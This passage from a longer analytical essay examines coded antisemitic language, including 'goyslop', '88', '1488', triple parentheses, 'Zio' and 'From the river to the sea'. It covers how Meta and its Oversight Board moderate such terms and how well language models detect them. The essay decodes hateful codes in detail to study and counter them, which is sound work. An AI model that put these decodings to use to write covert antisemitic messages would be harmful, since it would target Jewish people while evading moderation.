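People now also use "goyslop" for things other than food. One "Goyslop Tierlist" ranks energy drinks alongside Fox News, Spotify Wrapped and the streaming site Twitch. Benzoni reads this as the conspiracy theory extending to a new field, since antisemites have long claimed that Jews control the media. That may be true of some users, but "slop" by itself was broadening in the same way at the same time, from bad AI-generated content to anything cheap and mass-produced, and Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025.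 Either explanation would account for the wider range of targets. One X user, posting a cartoon frog popular on 4chan, complained that ordinary people had made "goyslop" so popular that it had lost its original meaning.

### Three people who use the same word

Suppose three people post "Stop eating goyslop" above the same picture of a burger. One is a conspiracy theorist who believes Jews control the food industry and wants fellow believers to recognise him. Another is a wellness creator who knows where the word came from but says she means only processed food. The third is a teenager who learned the word from videos like hers and thinks it is just a funny name for junk food. Do they all say the same thing?

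The argument that they do starts from the word itself. "Goyslop" is much less opaque than "cosmopolitan". Anyone who knows its parts can see that it means slop for non-Jews, which suggests that someone is serving it to them. On this view, the teenager is like a tourist who repeats a foreign insult without understanding it. He has still said something insulting, even though we wouldn't blame him for it.

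One argument for judging a word by its current use is that people rarely mean what the parts of their words once meant. "Goodbye" began as "God be with you", and atheists say it too. If enough teenagers learn "goyslop" as a name for junk food and use it that way with one another, that is what it means among them. This seems right about the teenagers, because their friends understand the word as they do. It doesn't excuse a tourist who unknowingly repeats an insult in a foreign language, because the people around him know what it means.

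The wellness creator is a harder case. Under the definition of intent used so far, she is innocent because she did not choose the word to send a hateful message. Many people would find that too lenient, since she knows that some of her followers will receive that message and she could have written "junk food" instead. A definition based on intent therefore has to specify whether a speaker must want to send the message or only know that she is sending it.

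Real creators may be less innocent than this one. Benzoni describes one who used the word in 37 videos in six months. A post tagged #health, #goyslop and #noticer drew 205,000 engagements. "Noticer" is far-right slang for someone who claims to see Jewish influence at work, so the tag suggests that the creator was knowingly using the code, though they may have copied it from a popular post.

Under Quaranto's version of shared code, all three might send the hateful message, like the farmer who complained about bankers. A narrower definition of the setting could avoid this by separating a teenager joking with classmates from a man posting to a white nationalist's followers. But a public post can reach both audiences.

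If the test is how the audience understands the word, the three posts get the same verdict whenever the same people read them. Jewish readers who know the word may hear an attack in each post, while the teenager's friends will hear none. Judging the posts by their effect would require an experiment that no one seems to have run. Like the "inner city" experiment, it would have some people read about "goyslop" and others about "junk food", then test whether their views of Jews predict their answers about food policy.

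### "Gorillion" and "-maxxing"

"Gorillion" has no innocent meaning. Holocaust deniers invented it to mock the figure of six million murdered Jews, as in "six gorillion", which implies that the number is made up. Benzoni found years of steady use on forums, then a sharp rise on X from October 2023 as the war in Gaza unfolded. Use on 4chan barely changed. The rise came from more people wanting to use an existing word, or at least seeing it.

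"Gorillion" can still be used innocently, because it sounds like "gazillion" and a child could repeat it as another silly number. But someone who just wants an absurdly large number has no particular reason to put "six" in front of it, so "six gorillion" is good evidence of hateful intent in almost any year.

The suffix "-maxxing", meaning to improve something as far as possible, has spread much further than "goyslop". It comes from forums for incels, men who define themselves by their failure to find sexual partners and often blame women for it. On those forums, "looksmaxxing" meant improving one's appearance, sometimes by surgery, among men who believed that looks determine a person's romantic prospects. It has since become a common word for self-improvement on TikTok.

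The formula for estimating a speaker's persona from a phrase shows how such a word stops being a signal. In an invented example, one user in 1,000 is an incel, incels write "-maxxing" in one post in 20, and everyone else does so in one post in 100,000. A post with the suffix then has an 83% chance of coming from an incel. If everyone else starts using it in one post in 200, the chance falls to about 1%, even though incels use it as often as before.

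Like a Type I dog whistle, the suffix "-maxxing" only showed who was speaking, and even the early uses did not necessarily attack anyone. Extremists have now begun to attach it to new words, as in "Holocaustmaxxing", which Benzoni describes as a mainstream form going back into extremist use. This is some evidence of who uses the suffix, but the hatred comes from the first half of the word, and nobody would suspect "sleepmaxxing" because of it.

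Benzoni contrasts these terms with compounds that 4chan users make from a homophobic slur. Nearly three-quarters of these compounds stayed on 4chan. They are too plainly abusive for anyone to repeat by accident. A word list detects them reasonably well, and they are the terms that spread least.

### "Willie Horton" after exposure

The name "Willie Horton" seems to have gone from successful code to public embarrassment within a few years. Mendelsohn and colleagues looked for racial dog whistles in speeches to the US Congress between 1920 and 2020. For several terms, they calculated how liberal or conservative the speakers who used them were on average, based on how members vote. In 1988, the members who mentioned Horton were extremely conservative on average. The average soon moved sharply in the liberal direction, and Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that the name "no longer functioned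 as a successful dogwhistle".

The speeches support a weaker conclusion, because a program found the name by matching text and did not separate attacks that used Horton from complaints about the advertisement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten conservatives with a score of 0.5 mention him. The next year the same ten do so again, and thirty liberals with a score of −0.4 accuse them of racism. The average falls from 0.5 to about −0.18, although the conservatives are using the name exactly as before. The real shift does show that critics of the name's use had started mentioning it too. Mendelberg's evidence from the campaign bears more directly on whether the name had also stopped influencing voters.

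Once a code becomes notorious, historians, journalists and opponents mention it often, so a smaller share of its uses are hateful. This matters for a moderation rule regardless of how exposing the code affected voters. A list that added "Willie Horton" after the exposure would mostly have flagged people who objected to the advertisement.

The same graphs suggest when other terms became codes. Speakers who used "property rights" grew more conservative from the 1960s onward, while the change for "welfare reform" came only in the 1990s. These shifts are useful clues, but they may only mean that conservatives had become more interested in the policies.

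Exposure also doesn't always weaken a code. "Goyslop" became more popular in the months when Jewish organisations and newspapers were explaining it. Saul's distinction between covert and overt dog whistles may explain why. Many people who post "goyslop" already know the code and enjoy it, so explaining it publicly doesn't put them off and may bring them new recruits.

### Whether use alone reveals a meaning

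If a word's meaning depends on how people use it, a system with enough text should be able to detect when the word becomes coded and when it stops being so. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested whether systems could detect new codes. They gave each system a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles in it, and asked it to find the rest. The collections were about 16,000 Reddit posts, all containing a dog whistle; about 300,000 posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right; and 7 million tweets.

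Older methods turn each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar neighbours get similar numbers, and then return the words whose numbers are closest to those of the known codes. These methods did very badly. Even on the Reddit posts, with each method at its best overall setting, the highest precision was 5.5%.

Sasse and colleagues built their own system, EarShot, which finds the posts most similar to those with known codes. One version then asks a language model to list the dog whistles in them. In its best result on Reddit, it found 56.3% of the dog whistles, and 20.3% of the terms it named were on the list. On Twitter, one model found 60.3% of the dog whistles, but fewer than one in 100 of the terms it named was on the list. A stricter version of EarShot raised that share to 10% on Twitter but found only 1.5% of the dog whistles, or about two.

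This partly understates what the systems can do, because a real code missing from the glossary counted as a mistake even though the task was meant to find new ones. The language models were also small and are now old. But as with GPT-3, their training data may have included the answers. They missed "Willie Horton" and "Federal Reserve", which people use in many different contexts, and often missed recent codes such as "jogger", a racist term from 2020. Because a good code is used in the same contexts as ordinary words, it is both hard to find this way and easy to deny.

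A term is easier to decode once it is already under suspicion. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from an incel forum and from Stormfront, then asked Llama 3.3, an open language model, to define words that experts had identified as each group's own. Given only a definition of in-group language, the model explained 44.7% of the incel terms correctly. Given fuller instructions that named the forum and its ideology, plus ten posts containing the word, it explained 90.3% correctly. With ten posts, it explained 73.5% of the Stormfront terms correctly.

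So the way group members use a term among themselves reveals much about its meaning, but sometimes not enough. One Stormfront post ends with "KLASP", which the model interpreted as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". It is a Ku Klux Klan abbreviation for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", and de Kock and colleagues point out that nobody could have worked that out from the context. For "apache", which comes from a meme mocking trans people, all ten example posts were about actual helicopters. In such cases someone has to supply the term's history, which may be years old by the time they do. De Kock and colleagues pooled posts from 2018 to 2024 and did not test whether meanings had changed over that period.

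### Whether a hateful origin taints every later use

Some people think that a word bigots made for a bigoted purpose stays hateful no matter who uses it. A dispute in November 2026 over "Zio", short for "Zionist", tested this view. On a podcast, a guest described the Jewish singer Regina Spektor as "a little Israel hardcore", and the comedian Bowen Yang answered, "Yeah, she's Zio." Berlatsky (2026), in *“Zio” Is A Neo-Nazi Slur*, traces the word to David Duke, a neo-Nazi and Klansman who used it against Jews. Yang apologised, saying it was upsetting to learn that he had adopted language the far right popularised.

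Rosenthal (2026), in *“Zio” Is Antisemitic, Say People Who Call Everything Antisemitic*, thinks Yang had nothing to apologise for, because he was answering a remark about Israel and was clearly calling Spektor a Zionist, not using a substitute for "Jew". Yang meant it unkindly, but contempt for someone's politics isn't by itself hatred of Jews. Others say that "Zio" is a natural abbreviation. If so, some speakers may have shortened the word themselves rather than taken it from Duke.

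The view that a word's origin decides whether it is coded hate gives strange results if applied strictly. The Language Log post *Ask LLOG* quotes a Wiktionary entry that lists the internet sense of "slop" as possibly short for "goyslop", which the entry traces to 4chan in 2016. Even if this uncertain etymology proved correct, nobody would conclude that people who complain about AI slop have been spreading antisemitism.

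The view also fails in the other direction, because it would treat "goy" as harmless in every use. In *‘Goy’ and ‘goyim’ are not pejorative terms* (2026), the lawyer Alan Dershowitz explains that the word originally meant "nation" and that the Bible applies it to the Jewish people themselves. In his Brooklyn childhood, a "shabbos goy" was a friendly neighbour who switched on the lights when religious law forbade Jews to do it. Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism, quotes a recent post calling Donald Trump a "shabbos goy" who sold out his country to Israel. The word's biblical origin doesn't make that post harmless. Dershowitz wonders whether to retire "goy", which would prevent some misunderstandings but would also let antisemites take a word away from Jews.

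The objection still holds as a point about evidence. An ugly origin is a reason to check whether some group still uses the word in the old way, as conspiracy theorists do with "goyslop". It also changes what we can infer about a speaker who has learned of it. Berlatsky's main complaint is about people who learn where "Zio" comes from, keep using it and dismiss anyone who objects. They may still mean only "Zionist", but they can no longer say they didn't know why it would hurt.

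The argument that a word's meaning is its present use doesn't settle what "goyslop" means, because the word has at least two present uses. The coded use can survive even if most people use the word innocently, just as "soy" is still an insult although people also use it to talk about food. But widespread innocent use makes a single post weaker evidence of what its author knew. In 2021 almost everyone who wrote "goyslop" was on the forums that invented it, so a post from that year is strong evidence that its author knew the conspiracy theory, while the same post from 2026 is much weaker evidence. A platform deciding whether to accuse the author should therefore consider how people used the word when he wrote the post. If it only wants to know what the post will convey to readers today, it should consider how they understand the word now.

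## Antisemitic symbols and disputed phrases

The meaning of "88" among neo-Nazis is undisputed, whereas people can argue about what "goyslop" means now. People who agree on every fact about the history of "From the river to the sea" still disagree about whether the slogan is antisemitic. Most antisemitic codes are more disputed than "88" and less disputed than this slogan. A rule that follows wording should work best where the covert meaning is most settled, so "88" ought to be its easiest case.

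### "88" and the triple parentheses

H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, so "88" stands for "HH", or "Heil Hitler". Neo-Nazis and their opponents would explain it the same way.

A ban on "88" would block many uses that have nothing to do with antisemitism. Many people born in 1988 put the number in their usernames. In Chinese, "eight" sounds like a word for getting rich, so 88 is a lucky number for shops and prices, and Chinese speakers also type it to say "bye-bye". Amateur radio operators sign off with it to mean "love and kisses".

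The formula for estimating a speaker's persona shows how much it matters whether other people also use a code. In an invented example, one account in 1,000 belongs to a neo-Nazi, one neo-Nazi in 20 has "88" in his username, and one other person in 200 does too. An account with "88" in its name then has only about a 1% chance of belonging to a neo-Nazi. Neo-Nazis also write "1488", in which the 14 refers to a white supremacist slogan of fourteen words. If one neo-Nazi in 50 uses that number and one other person in a million does, the chance is about 95%. The covert meaning is equally settled in both cases, but the chances differ so much because hardly anyone else has a reason to write "1488".

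The triple parentheses, as in "(((bankers)))", mark someone as Jewish. They began in 2014 as a written version of the echo that a far-right podcast played over Jewish names. By 2016 harassers on Twitter were putting them around the names of Jewish journalists, and a browser extension could add them automatically. Many Jewish users then put the marks around their own names in defiance, and non-Jewish users joined them in solidarity.

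A ban on triple parentheses would have punished the people they were meant to intimidate, some of whom put the marks around their own names. But a program can check whether the name inside the marks is the account's own, which makes this reclaimed use much easier to exempt than a reclaimed slur. Some cases would remain difficult. A bigot can pose as a Jew by calling himself "(((Shlomo)))", and anyone who explains the symbol has to print it. Some people also used such brackets for online hugs before they became an antisemitic symbol. Still, few codes have a more consistent meaning than triple parentheses around someone else's Jewish name.

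### How Meta sorts extremist symbols

Meta treats symbols differently depending on how many innocent uses they have. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, describes the company's three lists in its decision *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025).

Meta has a very short list of notorious symbols that banned groups use "routinely and heavily". A much longer list contains symbols that people mostly use in connection with such groups or their ideologies, such as the kolovrat, a kind of swastika popular with neo-Nazis and some pagans. Ordinary moderators remove symbols on either list unless the post falls under an exception, such as political discussion. Another very short list contains symbols with common innocent uses, including the Odal rune, which the Nazis adopted from an old European alphabet. Meta leaves those to specialists, who usually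 remove them only if the context points to a banned ideology.

This is sensible, and "1488" would fit one of the stricter lists while "88" would fit the lenient one. However, Meta also removes any listed symbol posted without a caption or other context, even one from the lenient list. That might be tolerable for an old rune, but a platform that did the same with "88" would delete photographs of football shirts with that number. Meta does at least remove a captionless rune without a strike against the user's account, whereas it issues a strike for a notorious symbol that fills the picture.

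The Board used three Instagram posts to examine how to weigh context. One showed a woman wearing an iron cross with a swastika and a T-shirt that read "Defend Europe", a white supremacist slogan, in a typeface associated with the Nazis. The caption contained an Odal rune next to symbols forming a rifle. The Board thought that each signal might be insufficient alone but that together they were "explicit glorification" of white supremacy.

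There is a simple way to model this. Take the odds that an author is a white supremacist before seeing any signals. Let *u*₁ be how often white supremacists post the first signal and *v*₁ how often everyone else does, and so on for the other signals. Then

odds after the signals = odds before × (*u*₁/*v*₁) × (*u*₂/*v*₂) × ...

If the odds that a poster is a white supremacist start at 1 to 1,000, a rune that is ten times as common among white supremacists as among other people raises them only to 1 to 100. A slogan that is 200 times as common then raises them to 2 to 1. This multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. A jeweller who sells Viking designs may post runes, swords and remarks about ancestors together, and counting each separately would overstate the odds that he is a white supremacist.

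The swastika was surely the main reason for the Board's decision on the "Defend Europe" post. The Board's reasoning about a post advertising art prints is more questionable. That post showed an Odal rune wrapped around a sword, with a quotation about blood and fate from the German nationalist Ernst Jünger. The caption gave a history of the rune that left out the Nazis, and called it a symbol of "heritage, homeland, and family". The Board let the post stay, partly because the sword was a "single indicator", but someone else could easily have counted the quotation and the selective history as indicators too. The verdict may well be right, since Jünger criticised the Nazi party and an artist might admire old runes, but a moderator couldn't reliably reproduce it by counting indicators.

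The remaining post showed a kolovrat and the words "Slavic Army" over a woman's scarf, with a caption about Slavic pride and the hope that her "people will wake up". Meta removes the kolovrat by default, but the members disagreed about what this user had meant by it. A majority thought the post glorified white nationalism, while a minority denied that Slavic pride has any automatic link to white nationalism.

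Meta told the Board that it had never systematically audited its strictest or its most lenient list. The Board recommended that Meta audit the lists regularly and publish an account of how symbols get onto them. In *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta agreed to publish its definition of a "reference" to a banned group and said it was assessing whether the other recommendations were feasible. Its website still showed the same responses in July 2026.

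A list of symbols also needs new entries. In its *Policy Advisory Opinion* of February 2025, CyberWell, a group that monitors online antisemitism, gave the example of the inverted red triangle, arguing that people now used it to incite violence against Jews and Israelis. Hamas uses such a triangle to mark targets in its videos. But financial websites also use one to show that a share price has fallen, so a platform would have to put the symbol on the lenient list or hire many people to restore wrongly removed posts about the stock market.

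### "109 countries", "globalist" and Soros

Some expressions have both a well-documented covert meaning and an everyday one. Antisemites claim that 109 countries have expelled the Jews, and conclude that the Jews must have deserved it. (The count includes cities and small principalities, and some places more than once.) They may write "110" to suggest that another expulsion is due.

"We deliver to 109 countries" is unrelated to the antisemitic use of the number. "109 countries can't all be wrong" looks much worse because it makes little sense without the code. But suppose that 109 countries have just voted for a United Nations resolution criticising Israel, and someone posts that sentence in a thread about the vote. The sentence then has an ordinary meaning, although the topic is close to the one that antisemites use the number for. A classifier would need the thread and information about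 the vote to detect that meaning.

"Globalist" is ambiguous in the same way as "cosmopolitan", since it can be code for Jews or an ordinary word for people who favour free trade and international institutions. In March 2018 Donald Trump called Gary Cohn, his departing economic adviser, a globalist. Cohn is Jewish and had just resigned after opposing new tariffs. Both senses fit him, so we can't tell from the word alone which one Trump meant.

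Attacks on named people are a little easier to judge. George Soros, a Jewish investor who survived the Nazi occupation of Hungary, has given billions of dollars to liberal causes. Saying that he funded a prosecutor's election campaign is no more antisemitic than saying that a conservative billionaire funded the opponent's. Saying that he secretly directs the world's governments is very different, because it credits one Jewish man with the power that conspiracy theorists have long attributed to Jews in general. Blaming the Rothschilds, a Jewish banking family, for current events is a stronger sign of antisemitism than blaming Soros. They have far less political influence today than he does, so the idea is more likely to come from an old conspiracy theory.

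A person can repeat the theory about Soros without knowing that he is Jewish. That person has not attacked Jews under a definition based on intent, but the claim may still carry an antisemitic message under a definition based on shared code.

### Two definitions of antisemitism

Two rival definitions of antisemitism treat such cases differently. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted its working definition in 2016, and many governments and universities use it. Its central phrase describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews" (quoted in Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*). Scholars of Jewish history, the Holocaust and related fields published the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism in 2021 as an alternative. It defines antisemitism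 as discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews.

The IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration both follow meaning rather than wording. The IHRA text never mentions codes, but its examples include "stereotypical allegations" about Jews and their collective power, and "Zionists run the banks" can be such an allegation even though it doesn't name Jews. The Jerusalem Declaration is more direct, stating that antisemitism can be "explicit or coded" and giving the claim that the Rothschilds control the world as a coded example.

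The IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration differ much more on Israel. The IHRA's examples of antisemitism include denying Jews "their right to self-determination", for instance by claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour. The IHRA definition also exempts criticism "similar to that leveled against any other country" and calls for considering the overall context. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, it is not antisemitic in itself to oppose Zionism as a form of nationalism, or to support full equality for everyone "between the river and the sea", in one state or two. The Declaration does classify denying the right of Jews in Israel to exist and flourish as Jews as antisemitic.

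The table applies both definitions to "Zionist" and to the slogan, with the speaker's meaning already known.

| Statement | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| "Zionists control the media", meaning Jews | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| "Zionists defend a racist state", meaning supporters of Israel | Possibly antisemitic | Not antisemitic in itself |
| "From the river to the sea", meaning that Jews must leave | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
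| "From the river to the sea", meaning one state with equal rights for all | Possibly antisemitic, as it would end the Jewish state | Not antisemitic |

The best argument for the IHRA definition is that people can discriminate against Jews collectively as well as individually. If someone thinks every nation deserves a state except the Jews, he is applying a rule to Jews that he applies to nobody else, even if he only talks about states. About half the world's Jews live in Israel and would bear the consequences if he got his way. Critics answer that a Palestinian whose family lost its home in 1948 has an obvious reason to oppose the Jewish state, and would have the same reason whoever had founded it. A rule that makes this position suspect will silence many people who don't hate Jews. Kenneth Stern, who led the drafting of the text that IHRA adopted, has objected to using it to police speech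 on campuses.

Supporters of the Jerusalem Declaration say that it protects Jews the way hate-speech rules protect everyone else, by forbidding attacks on people but allowing attacks on states and ideologies. Its critics reply that this gives antisemites an easy excuse. Someone who wants the Jews of Israel to be defenceless can describe his wish as a constitutional proposal, and under the declaration he gets the benefit of the doubt. This is a real drawback, but any rule that protects sincere advocates of a single state will also protect some insincere ones.

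### "Zionist" as a stand-in for "Jew"

Meta has tried to identify when "Zionist" means "Jew" without deciding what the word means in general. Its policy protects people from attacks based on religion or nationality but lets users insult supporters of a political movement. For years it treated "Zionist" as a proxy for Jews or Israelis only when users compared Zionists to rats or when the context made the substitution clear, as in the company's example, "Today the Jews celebrate Passover. I hate those Zionists."

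In July 2024, Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* extended the rule. The company had consulted 145 people and groups and found "nothing approaching a global consensus" on what the word means. It decided to remove attacks on Zionists that are not explicitly about the political movement and that do one of the following:

- claim that they run the world or control the media
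- compare them to pigs, filth or vermin
- call for physical harm to them
- deny that they exist
- mock them for having a disease

The idea is that what someone says about Zionists shows whom they mean by the word. This works well for the claim that Zionists control the media, which is an old accusation against Jews and would be a strange thing to believe about everyone who supports a national movement. The Forward, an American Jewish publication, thought the point so obvious that it asked why this hadn't always been the standard.

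The reasoning is weaker for the word "pigs". Antisemites have compared Jews to pigs for centuries, which is why the Forward considered that insult obviously antisemitic too. But people also call policemen and capitalists pigs, and someone whose village has just lost its olive trees to Israeli settlers may use the word about Zionists in the same way. Meta's rule exempts explicitly political attacks, but someone writing an angry four-word post may not make the political point explicit.

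The American Jewish Committee (2024), an advocacy group that Meta consulted, supported the change. It said that people often use "Zionist" as coded language to attack Jews, and that the vast majority of Jews worldwide are Zionists in the sense of believing that Israel has a right to exist. The second claim helps to explain why an attack on Zionists feels like an attack on Jews, but it doesn't show that the attacker means Jews. Similarly, someone could despise the cause of Irish independence without despising the Irish, even if most Irish people support it.

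The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh (2024) warned in a joint statement with Jewish Voice for Peace and others that Meta's rule on the term "Zionist" would further conflate a political ideology with Jewish or Israeli identity. Novara Media's *Meta Extends Ban on the Term 'Zionist'* (2024) added that a rule about a byword for "Jew" or "Israeli" appears to conflate Jews with Israelis, which many people consider antisemitic. That criticism seems a bit unfair to Meta, since a rule can protect two groups without treating them as the same. The concern in the joint statement is more serious, because moderators who learn that "Zionist" is often a proxy may assume that it always is.

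Meta left open whether to allow the statement "Zionists are war criminals". Its policy bans comparing a protected group to criminals, but the company recognised that people use a nationality as shorthand for a government or an army, as when they say "the Americans" bombed somewhere. It sent a set of cases to the Oversight Board for guidance.

The rule still seems to stand, though its status is a little uncertain. In January 2025 Meta replaced its hate-speech policy with one on "hateful conduct", which significantly broadened the content it allows, according to Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections*. But in March 2026 Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy still prohibited direct attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions", so the distinction behind the rule survived. The July 2024 announcement was also still online that month, with no notice of withdrawal.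 This evidence doesn't show how consistently moderators apply the rule.

### "From the river to the sea"

In the slogan "From the river to the sea", the river is the Jordan and the sea is the Mediterranean. People who know the slogan agree that it refers to the land between them, which includes Israel, the West Bank and Gaza, but they disagree about what its users want to happen to the Jews who live there.

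The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024) traces the slogan to the Palestinian protest movement of the late 1940s, long before Hamas existed. Hamas put it in its 2017 charter. Some people use it to demand the removal of Jews, and others to call for one state with equal rights, two states, or an end to the occupation. Israel's Likud party used a similar phrase in its 1977 platform to claim the whole territory for Israel.

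The Board considered three Facebook posts from November 2023, weeks after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and during Israel's offensive in Gaza. The first was a comment that combined the slogan with the hashtag "#DefundIsrael" and hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag. About 8 million people viewed the second, an image of watermelon slices spelling out the slogan, and 937 reported it. In the third, a Canadian community group condemned "Zionist Israeli occupiers" and expressed solidarity with Palestinian Muslims, Christians and anti-Zionist Jews.

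Every member agreed that all three posts could stay up, but they disagreed about a post that contained the slogan with no other sign of what the author meant. The majority thought that Meta should leave such a post up, because no one could tell from the phrase alone whether it was a call for violence. They also opposed using the phrase to trigger a review. A minority wanted Meta to presume that the slogan glorified Hamas unless the post gave clear signs that it didn't. In their view, the attacks of October 7 had changed the context so much that the slogan's earlier ambiguity no longer mattered.

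Under the minority's presumption, all three posts would have stayed up, and the minority wanted Meta to give moderators guidance on innocent uses. But a protester who wrote only the slogan would have to prove that she didn't support Hamas, which the majority thought an unacceptable burden on political speech during a war. Human Rights Watch's *Meta’s Oversight Board Rules ‘From the River to the Sea’ Isn’t Hate Speech* (2024) says that protesters widely use the phrase to show solidarity with Palestinians. The organisation had also warned the Board that Meta would remove far too much if it relied on automated tools to judge the phrase.

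Data on the slogan's use bear on how strong a presumption it deserves. Researchers working for the Board counted about 1,400 English uses on large public Facebook pages and groups in the six months before the attacks, and 82,082 in the months after. These posts mostly drew attention to suffering in Gaza, called for a ceasefire or supported Palestinian rights. None explicitly called for the death of Jews or supported the attacks. However, the data excluded posts that Meta had already removed, so the researchers would have found few posts that did either, even if users had written thousands.

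If most of the slogan's new users after October 7 were protesters with no sympathy for Hamas, the bare slogan became weaker evidence of support for Hamas, just as "-maxxing" stopped identifying incels once other people used it. The minority concluded the opposite, and their case is stronger if the rule follows audience understanding, because many Jewish readers took the slogan as a threat after seeing what Hamas did. October 7 could therefore make the slogan less hateful under a definition based on intent and more hateful under one based on how Jewish readers understand it.

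Campaigners were just as divided. The Forward's *‘From the river to the sea’ is not hate speech* reports that the ADL told the Board the phrase was hate speech, citing Hamas's charter and the fear the phrase caused Jewish and Israeli users, while the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, defended it as free speech. In April 2024 the US House of Representatives voted 377 to 44 to condemn the phrase as "an antisemitic call to arms". Germany's interior ministry designated it a Hamas slogan, but a court in Münster held that the phrase alone could not count as incitement because it has several meanings. Meta restricted some posts in Germany at the authorities' request.

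The decision was still on the Board's website in August 2026. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but the Board's wider recommendations are only advice, so Meta could still change its general approach to the slogan.

### Models with a definition in the prompt

Patel and colleagues tested whether eight language models could apply the IHRA definition to 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism from 2019 to 2023. Human annotators applying that definition had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic. The models were all open and released between July 2024 and March 2025, so today's best systems may do considerably better.

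Adding IHRA's examples to the definition raised the scores of most models but lowered those of Llama 8B and Mistral 24B. A prompt with five reasoning steps helped more consistently. Llama 3.1 70B reached the highest F1 score on the full collection, 0.66, with this prompt and a majority vote over 30 answers for each tweet.

The researchers then removed one instruction at a time. The models generally did worse without the instruction to look for sarcasm, quotation and coded language, and without the instruction to ask whether the tweet's author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. But removing the instruction to check the tweet against the IHRA definition may have improved most models' scores. This suggests that the models could already roughly identify antisemitism, and that the instructions helped mainly with working out what the author was doing.

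On an earlier version of the collection, which had 6,941 tweets, Llama 70B caught 78% of the antisemitic tweets and wrongly flagged about 8% of the others. Of the tweets it flagged, 68% were antisemitic. If it had the same error rates on a word like "globalist", and 1% of uses were antisemitic, that share would fall to about 9%.

All eight models gave the same wrong answer on 260 tweets. Patel and colleagues attributed 28% of these errors to tone, offensive language or stereotypes, and 25% to quotations and news reports. The models flagged a tweet that mocked conspiracy theorists by feigning shock at the idea that "Soros doesn't control all Jews". Llama's explanation treated the joke as a sincere claim about Soros's power. The models also flagged a tweet from a baseball fan who was sad to have missed "kikes" bobblehead night, which honoured the player Kiké Hernández. A model that makes this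 mistake is matching words, whatever definition its prompt contains.

Another error the models shared was labelling the tweet "Weapons made in Israel are used for genocide, for ethnic cleansing" as antisemitic. The annotators had applied the same IHRA definition the models were given and found the tweet not antisemitic, because it accuses a country without invoking a trope about Jews. Critics of the definition can cite this as evidence that it chills political speech in practice, even if a careful reader would apply it more narrowly. In general, though, the models were at a slight disadvantage because the annotators could look at images, links and replies, which the models were not given.

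*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, July 2026) tested GPT-4o and a very small version of Llama on a related task, deciding whether reports of events described antisemitic incidents. A news story condemning swastika graffiti would therefore count as a correct match, but a hate-speech detector should not flag it.

The researchers took 4,410 incidents from the AMCHA Initiative, which tracks antisemitism on American campuses, and 4,522 from the ADL. Both organisations also campaign against antisemitism, and the ADL had taken a side in the dispute over the slogan "from the river to the sea". GPT-4o recognised more than 90% of these incidents as antisemitic and did not mislabel any of the thousands of invented reports about harmless events such as Passover seders and Jewish folk dance classes.

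The next test showed that real articles about campus arguments over Gaza are much harder to judge than invented reports of events such as a seder. People with expertise in antisemitism labelled 224 articles from student newspapers, all containing words related to Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza. Only 19 described an antisemitic incident. GPT-4o found 10 of them and wrongly flagged 27 other articles, for a precision of 27.0%. That figure is rough because there were so few incidents, but the false-positive rate rose substantially, from zero on the invented reports to about 13%.

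Defining each type of incident in the prompt helped GPT-4o identify covert antisemitism, raising its F1 score for historical tropes from 61.8% to 74.7%. In one incident, someone chalked "Ye was Right" on a campus path, referring to antisemitic remarks by the rapper formerly known as Kanye West. The slogan's wording does not mention Jews or contain a trope, and in the outputs that Halevy and colleagues print, the model recognised the historical trope only when given the definitions. But definitions also led the small Llama model to label 13.4% of invented reports of innocent events as antisemitic, up from 1.6% without them.

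Halevy and colleagues tried to keep the dispute over Israel out of their test. They used only types of incident that both the IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration count as antisemitic, and dropped incidents that AMCHA had labelled solely as anti-Israel. But their prompt reintroduced some of the dispute. It used the US State Department's definition of antisemitic expression, which is IHRA's, and counted harm to Jewish students over their "perceived support for Israel" as targeting Jews. That wording covers attacks on students presumed to support Israel because they are Jewish, which are plainly antisemitic, but it could also cover a fierce argument with a Jewish student who has just given a speech for Israel, which might not be.

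### When the meaning is clear and the verdict isn't

Better decoding would fix many of the errors in these tests. A model could learn who Kiké Hernández is, recognize a joke about Soros, and process enough of a thread to determine whether "109 countries" refers to a vote or an expulsion. People could check its answers, because even those who disagree about Israel can agree on what those posts mean.

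Suppose a protester carries a sign with the river-to-the-sea slogan and explains that she wants a single democratic state in which Jews and Palestinians have equal rights, and that she would oppose anyone who tried to drive Jews out. Suppose also that everyone believes her, so no one suspects a covert message. Some supporters of the IHRA definition would still call her position antisemitic, because it would end Jewish self-determination. Supporters of the Jerusalem Declaration would call it a political position that people of goodwill can hold.

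More data about how people use the slogan could not show which side is right. A model that scores well on labels for her sign has learned to give one side's answer if annotators used the IHRA definition, and the other side's if they used the Jerusalem Declaration. A company that puts either definition in a prompt therefore takes a position on Israel, even if it doesn't mean to.

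## False accusation when a model infers hidden hatred

Everyone believes the protester with the sign when she explains what she means, but people suspected of speaking in code are rarely believed. If a model classifies a shop's claim to deliver to 109 countries as a hint about expelling Jews, the owner can hardly prove that he didn't mean it that way. How badly the mistake wrongs him depends on what the model's operator does next.

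### Labelling, removing and accusing

When a model classifies a post as coded hate, the operator can label the post in a database, remove it, or tell the author or other people that the author is hateful.

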